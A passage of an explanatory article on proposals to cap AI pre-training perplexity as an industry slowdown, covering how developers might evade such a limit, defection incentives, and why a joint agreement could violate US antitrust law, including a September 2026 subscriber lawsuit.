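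OpenAI's models illustrate his point. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 scored about the same on Pachocki's measure but 127 and 149 on overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave similarly, a perfectly enforced limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, and developers would probably put much more effort into reinforcement learning once the limit applied.

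Developers could also cheat fairly easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within the limit, while being just as useful. They think the proposal would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing down.

An agreement would also have to cover more than the leaders, because the best open-weight developers are only months behind and could catch up while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google waited. In Tullock's contest, a firm that promises to spend half as much can gain by breaking its promise if the others keep theirs. A shared limit therefore works only if someone can detect cheating quickly, and Altman and Brockman left open whether anyone could.

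### Why an agreement might be illegal

A developer can lawfully delay a model on its own, but it may break American antitrust law if it agrees with its competitors that they will all delay theirs. The law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer customers, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

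Tullock's contest shows why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors to spend less. If the three firms each halve their spending, their shares don't change and their profits double, while customers get worse models. An agreement to slow down for the sake of safety could have the same effect, so a court can't tell from the agreement alone whether the motive is safety or profit.

Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit on September 18, 2026, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy. But a signed promise to observe a common limit would give future plaintiffs much stronger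 evidence.

The companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work could go ahead without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance would make the government less likely to sue, but it wouldn't bind the courts or stop private customers from suing, and customers who win an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Pachocki's original idea of mandatory standards avoids much of the problem, because a developer that obeys a legal limit doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. But a legislature or regulator would have to be willing to set the limit, and until one does, each developer has to decide on its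 own how much delay it can risk.
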